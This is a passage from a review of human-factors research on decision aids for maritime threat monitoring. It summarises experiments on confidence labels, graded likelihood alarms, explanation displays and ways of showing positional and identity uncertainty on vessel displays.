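Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 undergraduates 200 missions each. In each mission, a map showed a search area and two uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles). Students had to pick the better vehicle based on how soon it would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these factors changed between missions, and conditions such as rain could alter a vehicle's figures. Software called the Recommender used the same information to choose a vehicle and presented its choice as Plan A. Students had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and then learned which plan was better.

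Plan A was the better choice in 75% of missions. For 67 of the students, the Recommender's advice also carried a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and their training explained that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance that the advice was right. The other 64 students saw no labels. The labels were accurate, since each appeared in 50 of every 100 missions, and the advice was right in 45 of the "highly confident" missions and 30 of the "somewhat confident" ones.

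Each student did half their missions with a basic display, which showed how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. For the other half, they used a fuller display that also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor. This display included bar graphs of the calculations, with a symbol for each condition they took into account. If the Recommender had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful student could find the mistake.

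The students who saw labels responded to them as follows.

| Display | Label | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Somewhat confident | 85% | 74% |
| Basic | Highly confident | 89% | 62% |
| Fuller | Somewhat confident | 89% | 75% |
| Fuller | Highly confident | 93% | 67% |

With either display, students accepted more advice when it was labelled "highly confident", whether it was correct or wrong. They also reached correct decisions faster, in 10.3 seconds on average compared with 12.0. So they used the labels. But Tatasciore and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, speed, workload or trust between the groups with and without labels. The group with labels accepted 89% of correct advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for the group without.

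### Where the gains went

The table below converts these percentages into mistakes per 1,000 missions. The "no labels" column applies that group's overall rates to the same mix of right and wrong advice.

| Mistake | No labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" (300 right, 200 wrong): correct advice rejected | 36 | 39 |
| "Somewhat confident": wrong advice accepted | 54 | 52 |
| "Highly confident" (450 right, 50 wrong): correct advice rejected | 54 | 41 |
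| "Highly confident": wrong advice accepted | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 158 | 150 |

When the Recommender was somewhat confident, students with labels caught two more errors but rejected three more correct recommendations. When it was highly confident, they rejected 13 fewer correct recommendations but accepted four more errors. Overall, students with labels made eight fewer mistakes in 1,000 missions, though rounding in the published percentages could account for several of these.

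The low-confidence label could do little to improve decisions because the advice under it was still right 60% of the time. Suppose the label makes a student ten percentage points more likely to reject advice, without helping the student tell which advice is wrong. Over 500 missions with this label, the student catches 20 more errors but rejects 30 more correct recommendations. That is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. In the experiment, the two mistakes counted equally. At sea, their relative harm depends on what the system recommends. If it recommends treating a vessel as harmless, following a wrong recommendation could let a saboteur through, so extra doubt may be worthwhile. If it recommends sending a patrol, extra doubt could make the operator miss the saboteur.

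A low-confidence label would be more useful if it led people to check the evidence. Under the label "somewhat confident", students rejected 74% of wrong advice with the basic display and 75% with the fuller one, although the fuller one contained the clue. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that the low-confidence label might prompt students to study the graphs, which would make the fuller display most valuable in those missions. Students took longer over these missions, so some may have looked for the clue and not found it.

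Students in both groups may also have relied too much on the Recommender. They chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions without the Recommender, but only about 73% of the time when it was wrong. The practice missions were different from the ones with the Recommender, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same missions.

In the experiment, the researchers assigned the labels at random among the right and wrong recommendations, so a "somewhat confident" mission was no harder for the student than any other. A real vessel classifier, however, is likely to report low confidence when the radar return is poor or the camera image is blurred, and the operator will find those cases hard too. The students also had no other tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that labels may help more when other tasks compete for attention, as in some experiments with graded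 alarms. A busy operator could use the labels to decide which flag to check first, which the students never had to do.

### More explanation, more agreement

The fuller display improved accuracy. Among students who saw no labels, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91% and sped up correct decisions by about a second. Rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Overall, the share of correct decisions rose from about 82% to 86%. Chan found much the same with vessel recommendations, where written reasons mainly stopped people from rejecting good advice.

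Tatasciore and colleagues also review other experiments with uninhabited vehicles, some of which had less favourable results. Two earlier studies from the same group also found that fuller explanations made people more willing to agree with the software, with most of the benefit coming from correct advice. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that participants given more explanation rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

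Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the software would be. Fuller explanations helped people reject wrong advice in the low-reliability blocks but not in the high-reliability blocks, perhaps because people saw little reason to study how the software worked when they expected it to be right. An agency would normally deploy only a fairly reliable system, so its operators may be disinclined to read the explanation on the rare occasions when it would reveal a mistake.

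Statements about conditions have done better in some of these tasks. Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020) combined explanations with remarks about uncertainty, such as the uncertain effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. Tatasciore and colleagues report that this could increase acceptance of correct advice. A maritime equivalent would be "length estimated from one radar return", which, unlike "somewhat confident", identifies a specific weakness the operator can check.

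### Pilots who saw confidence change

The best-known result in favour of confidence information comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle in-flight icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

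Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response did not work. Participants in the vehicle task could not reverse their decisions. A coast guard operator's situation is closer to that of the pilots, since a patrol boat can turn back and a cleared ship can return to the watch list if someone is still monitoring it.

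Many pilots said that they simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, so they rejected correct low-confidence advice along with the wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that this strategy worked well in the simulator, because the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, compared with 89% when it was high. The same strategy would have failed in the vehicle task. The table below compares this strategy with accepting all advice, assuming that half the advice carries each label and that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right choice.

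| Strategy | Vehicle task (90% and 60% right) | Icing aid (89% and 25% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all advice | 75% | 57% |
| Accept high confidence, reject low | 65% | 82% |

If an aid choosing between two options is known to be right only a quarter of the time, it would do better to recommend the other option. Part of the benefit for the pilots may therefore have come from a warning that the aid's designers could have acted on themselves. The result also shows why a "low confidence" label should come with a number. The same label can mean "probably right" in one system and "probably wrong" in another, and operators who move between the two would carry over the wrong habit.

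Flags for rare threats are more likely to resemble the icing aid. If only 15% of a system's threat flags are right, an accurate confidence label will usually show a low figure. An operator who dismisses every flag with 10% confidence will be correct nine times in ten but will also dismiss every real threat in that group, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether the display works. A better measure is whether low confidence leads the operator to call the ship or turn a camera on it. Neither experiment offered a step like this between accepting and rejecting.

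*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an earlier icing study, included pilots with no aid, which the later study did not. Each of its 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing condition and nine had one that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was particularly large with the display that gave commands. In maritime security, "AIS gap near cable" is a description and "Send patrol" is a command. An operator who doubts a command may have no description of the situation to fall back on, even if the command carries a confidence flag.

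### Grades on advice that is nearly always right

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, used a task that involved little besides the decision itself. Over three experiments, 113 adults at Flinders University in Australia judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was about 52 to 48, so the images were hard to tell apart. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. In the first and third experiments it added a certainty rating, such as "Orange 2.14", and in the second it gave only the colour.

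People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, whether or not it gave a rating. In all three experiments they would have done better to copy the aid every time. Bartlett and McCarley also calculated how well a person could do by combining both judgements perfectly. They used d′, which here measures how well someone tells orange images from blue ones. If the person and the aid make independent errors, the best possible result is:

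d′ together = √(d′ person² + d′ aid²)

The participants' average rates without the aid correspond to a d′ of about 2. The aid's d′ was 3, so the best combination would reach √(4 + 9) ≈ 3.6, or about 96% right. The participants' results with the aid correspond to a d′ of about 2.5.

The ratings contained enough information to close most of this gap. The way the aid produced them implies that a rating of 0.2 meant a 65% chance of being right, 0.5 meant 82% and 1.0 meant 95%. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone should therefore follow the aid when the rating is above roughly 0.55 and rely on their own judgment when it is lower. That rule would also have scored about 96%. But ratings that low came up in only about 15% of trials, and participants knew only that a higher number was better, so they had little chance to learn when to overrule the aid.

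Presenting the aid's confidence on an easier scale did not improve performance. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) compared the raw number, odds, a confidence rating, words, and words combined with a visual display, and found similar performance with all of them. Their study *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* varied the aid's reliability. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's judgements, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. The "somewhat confident" advice in the vehicle task was also right 60% of the time, which suggests that a flag at this level may be best used as a prompt to look for other evidence.

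The dot task leaves out most of the evidence an operator could check. A participant who doubted the aid could only look at the same image again, while an operator can check a vessel's history, compare radar with AIS or question the crew. The finding that applies best to operators is that people struggle to combine a machine's number with their own impression, even when the number is accurate and nothing distracts them.

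The format of a confidence label can matter when a system offers several possible answers, such as a classifier that lists a vessel as either a trawler or a cargo ship. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people, about half of them students, to match customers' emails to prepared replies. Software ranked eight replies and showed confidence levels for them as either decimals or traffic lights. For two of the ten emails, the top-ranked reply was wrong and the correct one was ranked second.

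For one email, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24. The traffic lights showed the first in yellow and the second, which was correct, in red. Of the people who saw lights, 84% found the right reply, compared with 96% of those who saw decimals. For the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, so both replies got a yellow light, and 88% of people with lights were right, compared with 66% of those with decimals. The matching colours may have led people to compare the replies themselves, while the decimals still showed one scoring higher. With only one email of each type, differences between the emails could explain part of the result. Even so, a vessel display that turns scores into colours should be tested on cases just above and below each cut-off, because the colours can make close alternatives look equal or lead operators to dismiss the right answer.

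### When the stated confidence is wrong

All these calculations assume that advice with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Software often overstates or understates its confidence, and a change in traffic or AIS data quality could make even well-calibrated confidence figures inaccurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of miscalibrated confidence with 126 people who identified cities from photographs. Participants chose one of three cities, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three equal-sized groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

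| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point error in either direction removed nearly half the benefit. Overconfidence raised the misuse rate from 28% to 41%, and underconfidence increased disuse by ten points. Most participants did not notice anything wrong, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although behaviour did.

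In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognised the fault, and people followed the overconfident AI's errors less often. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final results were not significantly better. They had lost trust in both the AI's percentages and its predictions, although the predictions were as accurate as before. If a vendor finds that the confidence figures on its flags are ten points too high, correcting them is likely to work better than sending operators a warning.

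People can learn to correct for misleading confidence figures if they find out often enough whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. They improved over repeated trials when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when it was wrong more often at higher confidence. They had no photograph or vessel to judge, so they could give the number their full attention. Operators on watch get this feedback far less often, and a correction they had learned would mislead them if a software update changed how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

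The wider literature is just as divided. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which confidence scores had little influence on trust, while the AI's stated and observed accuracy had more. It also cites a 2020 study in which the scores improved trust calibration but not joint decisions, as in the vehicle task. In a third study, overstating an AI's confidence improved people's final accuracy. Those people may have been ignoring too much good advice, as participants in the hostile-ship experiment did, in which case any push towards agreement would help. The same push would do harm among people who already agree too readily, and a vendor cannot know in advance which group a particular watch belongs to.

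The certainty an AI states can also affect how sure people feel about their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation made no difference. The effect is small, but it could mislead a supervisor who asks an operator how sure they are about a suspect vessel. The operator's answer may partly reflect the certainty shown on the screen, so the supervisor could count the same evidence twice.

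### When almost every alert is confident

Network security analysts work much like vessel monitoring operators, handling a long stream of alerts with little time for each. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, simulated this work with an AI tool that recommended a severity level for each alert. The participants were used to technical systems and alerts, but not all were professional analysts. The tool expressed confidence mostly through wording and visual emphasis, as many commercial products do.

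Participants moved more quickly towards accepting confident recommendations automatically when most of the recommendations they saw were confident. More varied confidence slowed this shift and made them consider alerts more carefully. They accepted firmly worded recommendations more often than cautious ones, and some gave the tool's tone as a reason. Participants who received misleading advice early tended to keep checking and overruling the tool even after it improved.

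These results are less conclusive than those of the vehicle experiment. Everyone saw the alerts in the same order, so the effect of frequent confidence is hard to separate from the effects of practice, tiredness or the particular alerts that came late in the session. The study also mixed wording, emphasis and earlier errors, any of which could have encouraged acceptance. However, it does address how often each label appears, which the vehicle experiment held constant by giving each label to exactly half the missions. Tatasciore and colleagues themselves suggest testing what happens when "somewhat confident" is rare.

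A low-confidence label would be very rare in vessel monitoring. In the earlier example of 2,000 vessels, 1,881 of the 1,883 unflagged vessels were harmless. A well-calibrated system that labelled every vessel would therefore show a label such as "harmless, 99.9% confident" almost everywhere, and operators could soon stop reading it. Showing confidence only on flagged vessels, and on unflagged ones for which the system has little data, would keep the label unusual enough to notice. Researchers could test this with the existing vehicle task by making the low-confidence label appear in five missions out of 100 instead of 50.

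## Alarms with several levels of likelihood

A system can also indicate its confidence through the alarm itself. Unlike a binary alarm, which is either on or off, a likelihood alarm has several levels, and each higher level means that a real event is more likely. On a vessel display, "elevated" might mean that a ship is worth checking and "critical" that it is more likely than not to be a threat. By contrast, the levels of a system such as PortGuard-AIS rise with the danger of the situation, and many collision warnings grow more urgent as the time to impact shrinks.

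Binary alarms and likelihood alarms both use the same number, which measures how strongly the evidence points to a threat. A binary alarm goes off when that number passes one threshold. Designers usually set the threshold low so that the alarm misses few threats, but this also causes many false alarms. A likelihood alarm normally keeps the low threshold and adds at least one more above it. The extra threshold shows the operator which flags passed the first one by a wide margin, but it doesn't detect any more threats.

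Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed alarms with several levels of likelihood and tested them on people doing a tracking task. The participants also had to judge from time to time whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal", and a simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. The graded alarm could help them divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. However, the experiment had only four participants, and the graded alarm worked better than a binary one only when the workload was high.

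### Splitting the 117 flags

In the example of 2,000 vessels, the system raised 117 flags, of which 18 were correct. A second threshold could split the 117 flags into two tiers.

| | Real threats | Harmless vessels | Share that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Elevated | 6 | 90 | 6% |
| No flag | 2 | 1,881 | 0.1% |

The gain is largest when operators can't check everything. If a station has time to check 50 flags a month and picks them at random from all 117, it will find about 8 threats. If it checks the 21 critical flags first and spends the other 29 checks on elevated ones, it will find about 14. The software detects threats no better than before, but operators find more of them because they check the most likely flags first.

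If operators stop checking the lower tier, they miss the 6 threats in it as well as the 2 that the system never flagged, for a total of 8 out of 20 instead of 2. Stopping would be understandable, because someone who checks 20 elevated flags has about a one in four chance of finding no threat. But a vessel flagged as elevated is still six times as likely to be a threat as the average vessel, and about 60 times as likely as an unflagged one.

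### Responses to each colour

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have measured how people respond to each level. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 master's students two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals by subtracting one three-digit number from another, while an alarm system judged about six containers of the finished product a minute. For each container, they decided whether to click "repair" based only on the alarm. They lost the same number of points for a needless repair as for a missed fault.

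Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty, and each of the three versions of the alarm flagged 68. The students practised with feedback, and the researchers then told them how often each colour was right.

| Alarm | Colour | Number of alerts | Share that were right | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
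| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

(The green light, which meant no alert, counts as a level.)

With the binary alarm, students ignored nearly half the alerts, a response to frequent false alarms that psychologists call the cry wolf effect. Grading the alerts by likelihood did not remove this effect. Students acted on no more alerts overall, but they now ignored mostly the yellow ones, which were the least likely to be right.

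Nobody could tell a true yellow alert from a false one, so the table gives a fair estimate of the errors. The binary alarm would lead to about 22 needless repairs and 13 ignored faults, a three-level alarm to 11 and 12, and a four-level alarm to 9 and 9. The measured results agree with these estimates. Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the binary alarm, and fewer again with four, but the improvement came from making fewer needless repairs. Missed faults, the more serious error for a coast guard worried about sabotage, did not fall significantly.

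The students also lost points through their response to yellow alerts in the three-level version. They acted on 23% of these alerts, which were right 29% of the time. Responding about as often as an alert is right is called probability matching. People who cannot tell the true alerts from the false ones should treat them all alike. Ignoring every yellow alert would have caused 15 errors, compared with about 20 for the students' mix of acting and ignoring. If the penalty for a missed fault had been more than two and a half times the penalty for a needless repair, acting on every yellow alert would have been best.

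### When people can look for themselves

A maritime security operator can usually check a flag before acting on it. Wiczorek and Manzey compared people with and without this option in an earlier experiment with the same simulated plant and 60 participants. Half had only the alarm, and Wiczorek and colleagues report that these people acted on about 70% of binary alarms, 99% of red alerts from a three-level alarm and 31% of yellow ones. The other half could also find out whether a container was faulty by pressing a "check" button, which opened a picture with 16 green marks if it was and 15 if it wasn't.

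| Alert | Checked first | Acted on without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | 92% | 1% |
| Three levels, yellow | 92% | 1% |
| Three levels, red | 37% | 63% |

When people had the check button, they made equally few wrong decisions with either alarm. Those with the graded alarm filled more orders correctly, probably because they saved time on red alerts. Judging from the percentages, they made about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with 63 for those with the binary alarm. However, they also repaired about ten containers per 100 without checking them, one or two of which needed no repair.

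So the top level made people rely on the system more, and in this task they were right to do so. The lower level also stopped being a problem, since people checked nearly all the yellow alerts. But a check took a click and gave a certain answer, whereas a radio call to a ship takes minutes and the master may lie. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey treat the burden of checking and the proportion of each type of alert as separate factors. At sea, both factors would vary between stations.

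Participants also trusted the graded alarm more, although it had the same underlying accuracy as the binary one and flagged the same containers. According to Wiczorek and Manzey, this is because a warning means only that something might be wrong, so a harmless container does not prove it false. This effect helps when people trust a system too little. However, a vendor could also use it to raise trust in a poor detector by relabelling its doubtful alarms as "elevated", because hardly any outcome can contradict that label.

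### More levels, or one stricter alarm

Students with the four-level alarm acted on almost every red alert, two thirds of the amber ones and hardly any of the yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had reduced the four levels to two, with red and amber meaning "repair" and yellow and green meaning "leave it". If so, a binary alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well.

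*Do we really need more stages?* tested that suspicion with 60 students in the same plant, again without a check button. One group got a strict binary alarm that went off only where the four-level version would have shown amber or red. It was right 69% of the time, but it left more faults unflagged than any other version. Yet the students who used it missed the fewest faults and were best at telling faulty containers from good ones. Students with the four-level alarm came second and told faulty from good containers significantly better than those with the ordinary binary alarm, while students with the three-level alarm did not.

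Everyone with the strict alarm got the same score, because they all repaired every flagged container and left every other one alone. By a measure that counts only agreement with the system, they relied on it completely, and they missed everything it missed. They still did better than people who acted on only some of the alerts from a more sensitive alarm. In the four-level group, 10 of 14 students ignored nearly all the yellow alerts, and half treated amber exactly like red.

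A strict alarm would be harder to justify at sea. With the proportions in the earlier experiment, someone who always obeyed the strict alarm would miss 7 faults and make 11 needless repairs, while someone who always obeyed the sensitive one would miss 1 and make 39. The strict alarm would therefore lead to 6 more missed faults and 28 fewer needless repairs, which is a worse result if a miss is at least about five times as harmful as a needless repair. Letting a saboteur pass is probably far more harmful than making five needless radio calls. Developers would also hesitate to sell a system designed to leave some threats unflagged, since they could be held responsible for those threats. The study therefore recommends four levels as a compromise.

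Other experiments have not settled the best number of levels. Balaud and Manzey (2015) found four levels better than three in an experiment with 48 people. Their paper, *Do we really need more stages?*, also describes two older studies with tasks closer to those on a naval display. Shurtleff (1991) asked people to identify polygons as friend or foe with alarms of four, six or eight levels. The four- and eight-level alarms outperformed a binary alarm, but no graded alarm outperformed another. St. John and Manes (2002) found that six levels helped people search a display for targets when they could hold the mouse over a location for a second to see it more clearly. A smooth risk gradient may therefore be little better than a few distinct levels, although none of these studies compared the two.

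Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, compared two-level and three-level alerts for conflicts between aircraft and found no benefit from the third level. However, the levels represented different distances between the aircraft, and distance is closer to a measure of danger than of how likely the alert is to be right.

### Graded messages in X-ray screening

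Graded alarms can also make people perform worse. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students to search X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, using software that drew a red rectangle around anything it detected. A binary version gave the message "Danger" or "Safe", and a graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe". With both of these versions, the students saw every image and could judge the evidence themselves. Each student knew whether their software was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

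Zhou measured performance as d′, the ability to tell bags with forbidden items from bags without. With the binary messages, students did better than the software alone at every level of reliability, though their advantage shrank from about 70% to 11% as the software improved. With the graded messages and the 90% reliable software, their d′ fell to 1.87, while the software alone reached 2.56. They would have matched the software by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe".

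It is unclear why the extra information did harm. At 90% reliability, only 16 of 100 images carried an uncertain message, so errors on those images alone could hardly explain the result. Perhaps seeing occasional uncertain messages made students doubt the confident ones too. The result could also be due to chance, because only six students worked at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded a participant for scoring below the software, although the 90% group with graded messages averaged below it too. The result is a reason to test a graded display with an accurate classifier before assuming that more levels are harmless.

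A third version of the software hid the images it judged safe, as a vessel display might hide low-risk traffic. Students with the 70% reliable software disliked this version, since it would have hidden 9 of every 30 forbidden items. Those with the 90% reliable software gave it their highest trust ratings, although only the difference in perceived reliability was statistically significant. It would still have hidden 3 of every 30 forbidden items, leaving students no chance to find them. Operators may therefore be most willing to let a system hide traffic when it rarely makes errors.

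### Which figure to put beside a level

People using a graded alarm still need to know what each level means. In the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, the students who learned hit and correct rejection rates scored lowest. With the less reliable detector, they averaged 9.9 points out of 15, compared with 11.0 for those who learned the predictive values and 10.6 for those who learned the overall success rate. Predictive values apply directly to the alert on the screen, whereas the students with hit rates also had to guess the base rate to interpret it.

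Du and colleagues judge behaviour against the predictive values. They argue that if 97% of unflagged cases are harmless, a person should leave about 97% of them unchecked. The students who knew that figure left 91% unchecked. But this is probability matching again. A person can't tell which 3% to check, so they should check either all the unflagged cases or none, depending on how serious a miss is. In this task, a check took time from the joystick and a wrong answer lost only 5 points, so it made sense to check almost none. The students with predictive values still came closest to that, so the ranking of the groups doesn't change.

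Alerts from the more reliable detector were right 78% of the time, yet students in all three groups reported a threat without looking at the photographs only 48% to 58% of the time. Some said steering was boring and they preferred to look at the photographs. An operator who has been watching an empty sea for hours might also open a flag out of boredom, which would do no harm as long as nothing else needed attention.

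Du and colleagues gave percentages, but they cite research showing that people reason more accurately with counts. A display could show "12 of the last 21 critical flags were real threats". Du and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009) in which an aid identified soldiers as friendly or "unknown". A soldier marked unknown could be friendly, hostile or neutral. People who learned how often that label meant an enemy relied on the aid more appropriately. The label "unknown" on a vessel without AIS is ambiguous in the same way.

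Predictive values change with the base rate, which is a serious drawback. If there were 2 threats a month instead of 20, only about 12% of critical flags would be right, and a display still showing 57% would encourage overtrust. Hit and correct rejection rates would not change, which may be why vendors prefer to quote them. A station that shows predictive values therefore has to keep recalculating them from confirmed cases, and with 2 threats a month, collecting enough cases would take a long time.

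Graded alarms may also reduce the effect of each false alarm on trust. According to Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines*, X. Jessie Yang and Julie Shah expected likelihood alarms to weaken the cry wolf effect. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) then found in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that greater transparency may weaken it. They measured trust from moment to moment and found that the average over the whole session described trust better than a questionnaire at the end. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes collecting such data by having people search for threats with four drones and rate their trust after every trial. A station that surveys its staff once a year would miss a fall in trust after a bad night and the recovery that followed.

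### Overreliance on critical, elevated and unflagged vessels

Grading probably raises the risk that operators will follow a false flag at the critical level. When people in the Berlin plant could not check alerts, about half of them acted on every alert if the alerts were right 50% of the time, and all of them did if the alerts were right 69% of the time. Critical flags in the maritime example are right 57% of the time, which is between the two. If operators sent a patrol to all 21 critical vessels without checking, 9 of the patrols would go to harmless ships. If all 117 flags had looked the same, operators would have learned to check first. The word "critical" adds to the risk because it suggests that the danger is great and that the system is certain. The label "more likely than not" would be less dramatic and would describe a 57% likelihood more accurately.

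Operators are more likely to ignore elevated flags than to rely on them too much. Only 6% of these flags are right, and the students ignored nearly all the alerts that were right 18% of the time. The students had no way to check those alerts, though, while a maritime operator has the track history and the radio. In this example, the station would also have time to check every elevated flag. Ninety-six a month is about three a day, which would take half an hour at ten minutes each. With ten times the traffic, the checks would take more than five hours a day, and the station would have to choose which flags to check. It could check a random sample, which would at least show whether the tier still contains threats, or add an amber level for the most doubtful cases and check all of those.

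A graded alarm usually changes nothing for an unflagged vessel, since the lowest threshold stays the same. But operators may come to treat elevated vessels as unflagged ones, and so leave a larger area unwatched without anyone having decided to. Designers can also divide the unflagged category into levels of likelihood, as Sorkin and colleagues did with one of their four levels. In Zhou's design, about one in five bags marked "Possible safe" held a forbidden item, compared with 2% to 9% of those marked "Safe". A similar mark would suit boats without AIS.

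## Threat symbols that show uncertainty

An alarm level covers the whole vessel, but an operator may be sure of some facts about it and unsure of others. The operator may know a radar contact's exact position but not its name, or know the name, owner and long port history of a ship that has switched off its AIS but not its current position. Some displays therefore show this uncertainty in the vessel's symbol, for instance by blurring it or drawing a circle around it.

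Uncertainty about a threat may concern a vessel's position, its identity or its intent (what the people on board plan to do). Operators need a radar sweep or a patrol aircraft to settle the position, and a camera or a radio call to settle the identity. For intent, they mostly have to watch what the ship does next. A single "uncertain" mark would not show them which of these to try. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale*, define threat evaluation as determining a target's intent, capability and opportunity. Opportunity depends largely on where the target is, and capability on what it is, so doubt about position or identity also makes the threat level uncertain. Helldin and colleagues saw a lack of research on making threat evaluation systems transparent to their operators, and interviewed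 operators about displaying uncertainty and the system's reasoning.

### Blur, transparency, size, ring and number

| Encoding | What the operator sees | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | A ship symbol with soft edges, like a photograph out of focus | A small symbol may become unreadable |
| Transparency | A faint symbol with the chart showing through it | It looks like a track that the system has dimmed as harmless |
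| Size | A filled circle over the area where the ship could be, larger when the position is less certain | A large circle looks like a large threat |
| Ring | An outline around the same area, with the chart visible inside | It looks like a highlight, and rings overlap in busy water |
| Number | A figure such as 0.6 beside the symbol | The operator may take it for a risk score |

A symbol's size shows uncertainty most directly when the uncertainty is about position. If a ship stops reporting its position while making 10 knots and goes no faster, it is within 5 nautical miles of its last reported position after half an hour and within 10 after an hour. A ring of that radius lets the operator see whether the ship could have reached a cable. But between the half hour and the hour, the area inside the ring quadruples from about 79 to 314 square nautical miles. If the designer fills it with colour,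 the ship whose position is least certain becomes the most conspicuous thing on the screen.

*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for Australia's defence department, found that most researchers had studied how to draw uncertainty and few had tested whether showing it helped people make decisions. Advocates of blur argue that people immediately recognise it as a sign of uncertainty, while a colour scale needs interpreting. Colour saturation, which fades uncertain items towards grey, also has supporters. However, greyish shades, like levels of dimming, are hard to tell apart, and saturation worked poorly in several studies in the review. One of those studies found that users preferred it anyway, so an agency that chooses a display based on staff preference could choose the wrong one.

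Even a good encoding may not help with difficult decisions, and the vessels that need an operator's judgement are usually the difficult ones. Chung and Wark describe an experiment by Leitner and Buttenfield (2000) in which people used maps to choose sites in wetlands. Showing uncertainty through texture or the lightness of a colour improved their choice of a conservation area, the easier task, but not their choice of an airport site.

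Static displays have mostly done better than animated ones. Aerts and colleagues (2003) presented forecasts of urban growth and their uncertainty either as two maps side by side or as a loop that switched between them four times a second. People preferred the side-by-side maps and were more confident in their estimates of the uncertainty when using them. Their estimates were not necessarily more accurate, but two other studies in the review also found animation less effective. Movement also attracts the eye, so if uncertain tracks blinked, small boats without AIS would distract operators throughout a night watch, whether or not the boats were dangerous.

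Canada has considered these choices for its Recognized Maritime Picture, a shared display of ships off its coast. Lapinski (2009) proposed an 11-step method for showing uncertainty on it. The designer has to establish why users need to see the uncertainty, and which kind, before trying different ways to draw it. Chung and Wark note that Lapinski did not test the method in an experiment.

### Uncertain position: locating a submarine

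A submarine crew that only listens can hear which direction a sound comes from, but not the source's range, speed or course. Many combinations of the three fit the same series of bearings. The crew can narrow them down by manoeuvring and listening again, but if they take too long, the other vessel may detect the submarine or leave the area.

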